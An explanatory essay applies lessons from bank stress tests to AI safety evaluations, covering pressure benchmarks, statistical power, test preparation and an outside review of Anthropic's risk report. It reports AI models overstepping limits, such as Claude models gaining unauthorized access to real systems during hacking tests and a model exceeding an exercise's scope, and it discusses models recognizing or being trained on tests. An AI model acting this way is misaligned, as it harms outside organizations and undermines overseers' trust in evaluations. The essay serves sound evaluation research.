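AI evaluators would repeat OFHEO's main mistake if they used results from old models to predict a new model's score under stress from its calm score. In PropensityBench, using Claude Sonnet 4's increase under pressure to forecast Gemini 2.0 Flash's score would have given about 13%, a sixth of the actual score. A company may also give an agent a payment tool a month after testing it, which is like adding new loans after a stress test.

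Any estimate of an untested crisis has to start from past data, but AI evaluators can replace old data much more easily than OFHEO could. They can test each new version of a model under stress before release, whereas a mortgage supervisor has to wait for borrowers to default.

### A danger that nobody put in the scenario

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. *Stress testing needs to reverse to move forward* (Tett, 2023) quotes Patrick Honohan, a former governor of Ireland's central bank, who pointed out that none of the Federal Reserve's stress tests had examined higher rates. A bank could have done well in all of them and still been vulnerable to rising rates.

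The run on Silicon Valley Bank was also faster than the rules allowed for. International standards required banks to prepare for losing at most 10% of their deposits a day, which was in line with earlier bank runs. Depositors took out almost a quarter of the bank's assets within hours and were about to take another half when it closed.

Evaluators can also be wrong about which scenario they are running. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Nobody had planned to test how a model would treat real systems it had been told were simulated.

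Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the incidents because the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

No list of scenarios can be complete, so missing one danger doesn't make a test worthless. But it is a mistake to treat a pass as evidence about conditions nobody tested. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, suggested reverse stress tests as one way to find dangers that other tests miss. A reverse test could have found the danger that rising interest rates posed to the bank, but only if the search had included rising rates.

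### Severe shocks and optimistic assumptions

In the Bank of England's 2021 stress test, the scenario had world economic growth falling about seven standard deviations below its average, a shock similar in size to the collapse of 2020. Yet the banks' main capital ratio fell by only five or six percentage points, and every major bank passed. But an estimate based on share prices at the time implied that a severe fall in world stock markets would leave major UK banks £50 billion to £60 billion short of capital.

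The result was probably mild partly because much of the simulated world stayed calm. Banks could still borrow, though at higher cost, no large foreign bank collapsed in a disorderly way, and the banks knew in advance when the recession would end. In 2020, by contrast, markets recovered only after central banks intervened on a huge scale. If a test leaves out how a crisis spreads, a deeper recession may not make the result much more realistic.

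The Bank of England also supervises the banks it tests, so a bad result would reflect poorly on its own work. It presented the 2021 test as a check on its existing judgment that the banks were resilient. The result may still be right, since reforms after 2008 did strengthen banks, estimates based on share prices have their own errors, and the Bank's 2016 test had found weaknesses at three large banks. But repeated passes could also mean that the test is lenient.

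An AI evaluator can make the same mistake by giving an agent an extreme deadline while everything else works perfectly. In the test, the monitoring software may catch every forbidden action and a reviewer may answer every alert within a minute, but a real outage could disable the monitoring and overwhelm the reviewer.

Developers test their own models, which also gives them a conflict of interest. This can bias the results even when everyone is honest, because someone who repeatedly has to choose between two reasonable assumptions may keep choosing the more convenient one. The best argument for letting developers run the tests anyway is that they know their models well and have internal data that outsiders usually lack.

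### Preparing for the test

The law required OFHEO to describe its test in enough detail that anyone with the data could run it. In 1999, OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress that the model "can't be a black box". OFHEO published every equation and parameter, partly so that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could predict how much capital they would need.

Frame and colleagues argue that publishing the model turned the test into a compliance exercise. The companies had less reason to improve their own risk management and could take on risks that the model measured badly. Publication also made the model harder to update, because each change to the rule had to go through public comment. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget, and the companies had powerful allies there. The study doesn't establish how far the companies deliberately exploited the model's weaknesses.

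AI developers can even train a model on the test itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be a bigger problem for AI than for banks, because the capital a bank raises to pass a test can absorb any kind of loss, while a model that has only learned how to respond to one scenario may be no safer in others.

Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends reporting how well a model resists both familiar and new kinds of attack. A model that resists only the familiar attacks has probably learned only to pass the test.

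Secrecy has a cost too. Frame and colleagues could rebuild OFHEO's test and find its flaws because OFHEO had published the details.

### Samples too small to detect a difference

Kaur sets out three conditions that an evaluation must meet before its results can support claims about real use:

- It has enough trials to detect differences that matter.
- Its inputs resemble those in real use.
- Good results carry over to situations that aren't in the test.

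Many evaluations don't meet the first condition. Suppose a new model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of requests, half the old model's rate of 1%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would have only a 23% chance of detecting this improvement. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 requests for each model, but the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100.

Testing with too few runs can also hide the effect of pressure. If a deadline doubles a model's misbehavior rate from 1% to 2%, an evaluator needs about 1,800 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With 100 runs in each, the evaluator will usually find no significant difference and may wrongly conclude that deadlines are harmless.

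Kaur also calculates how much a result with no failures should change somebody's mind. The calculation compares two possible misbehavior rates and asks how much more likely *n* clean answers would be at the lower rate:

*strength of evidence = [ (1 − lower rate) / (1 − higher rate) ]ⁿ*

The table applies this to 520 answers without a failure.

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Evidence for the lower rate |
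|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 |

A stress test that finds no failures is good evidence that common failures are absent, but almost no evidence that rare ones are. By the rule of three, for example, if a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate under those conditions is still about 0.3%.

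Kaur adds, correctly, that when failures are common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At a failure rate of 1%, an evaluator would expect about five failures in 520 answers, so finding only one, like finding none, suggests that the rate is lower than 1%. This doesn't mean that a clean benchmark can outweigh a dangerous answer that testers have reproduced, because that answer proves that the model can give it.

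The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts, and a model that passes one prompt in a group will probably pass the others. If each group has 25 prompts and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

A test that better separates acceptable models from unsafe ones can help more than a larger test. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign is 9-to-1 evidence that the model is acceptable. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure is only 1.5-to-1 evidence. Similarly, an evaluator learns little about any one model from a stress scenario so extreme that nearly every model fails it.

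Kaur made up these success rates for illustration. To measure the first, evaluators would have to run the campaign on models they already know are unsafe. The second is harder to measure, because they would need models they know are acceptable.

Running more trials also doesn't make the inputs more realistic. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

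### Testing a model and deploying a system

A test of the model alone can miss the effect of the system around it, as the two medical assistants described by Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate. The same researchers compared 180 transcripts from three models, each in four setups that ranged from a plain chatbot to one with instructions to help users check its answers. Raters scored how well the answers supported such checking, on a scale from 0 to 2. The instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 in every setup. A company that saw the improvement in Claude and used the same instructions with GPT-4o would be relying on a safeguard that did nothing. The experiment tested helpful explanations, not rule-breaking under pressure, so it supports the general argument but doesn't show how large the effect would be under stress.

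The most practical objection is that every company's system is different, so only tests of the model itself can be run cheaply and compared between developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that comparisons matter, but reply that researchers can test every model in the same few standard setups. This would make comparisons fairer, though a company with unusual tools would still have to test its own system.

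A test of the model alone can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. This is strong evidence of a problem with the model, but it doesn't show how often a product with working safeguards would do the same.

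### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses the danger of misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, partly because the models probably didn't have strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior would probably have been noticed, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

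Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

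Because capabilities are growing quickly, it matters why a model's risk is low. If a model is safe mainly because it can't cause a catastrophe, its record gives little reason to expect a more capable successor to be safe.

Anthropic's report lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that Anthropic raised its own estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months. It would have had little reason to publish either if it only wanted to reassure people.

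Jurkovic and colleagues saw the internal version of the report but no other evidence, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing. METR had much more access for a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check that evidence and have to trust METR's judgment.

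### Matching safeguards to problems

| Problem | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|
| The stress model relies on old or calm data | New stressed runs for each version of the model |
| The scenario leaves out a danger | Several different scenarios, plus reverse stress tests |
| The assumptions are too optimistic | Outside evaluators who can change the assumptions and publish the results |
| The developer has prepared for the test | Hidden scenarios that change regularly |
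| The sample is too small | A sample size chosen in advance to detect a specified difference |
| The test leaves out part of the system | Tests of the whole system, repeated whenever its tools or safeguards change |

Some of these safeguards conflict. Outsiders need details of a test to find its bad assumptions, but a developer can use the same details to prepare for it. As a compromise, an independent body could keep the current scenarios secret, publish its methods and sample sizes immediately, and release each set of scenarios after it stops using them. Kaur similarly recommends that independent bodies hold test prompts under controlled access.

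Evaluators should usually correct problems with the test scenario and the system being tested before they run more tests. Running ten thousand tests on an agent without its payment tool would give a precise estimate of its failure rate in those tests, but wouldn't show how often it would make unauthorized payments with the tool.
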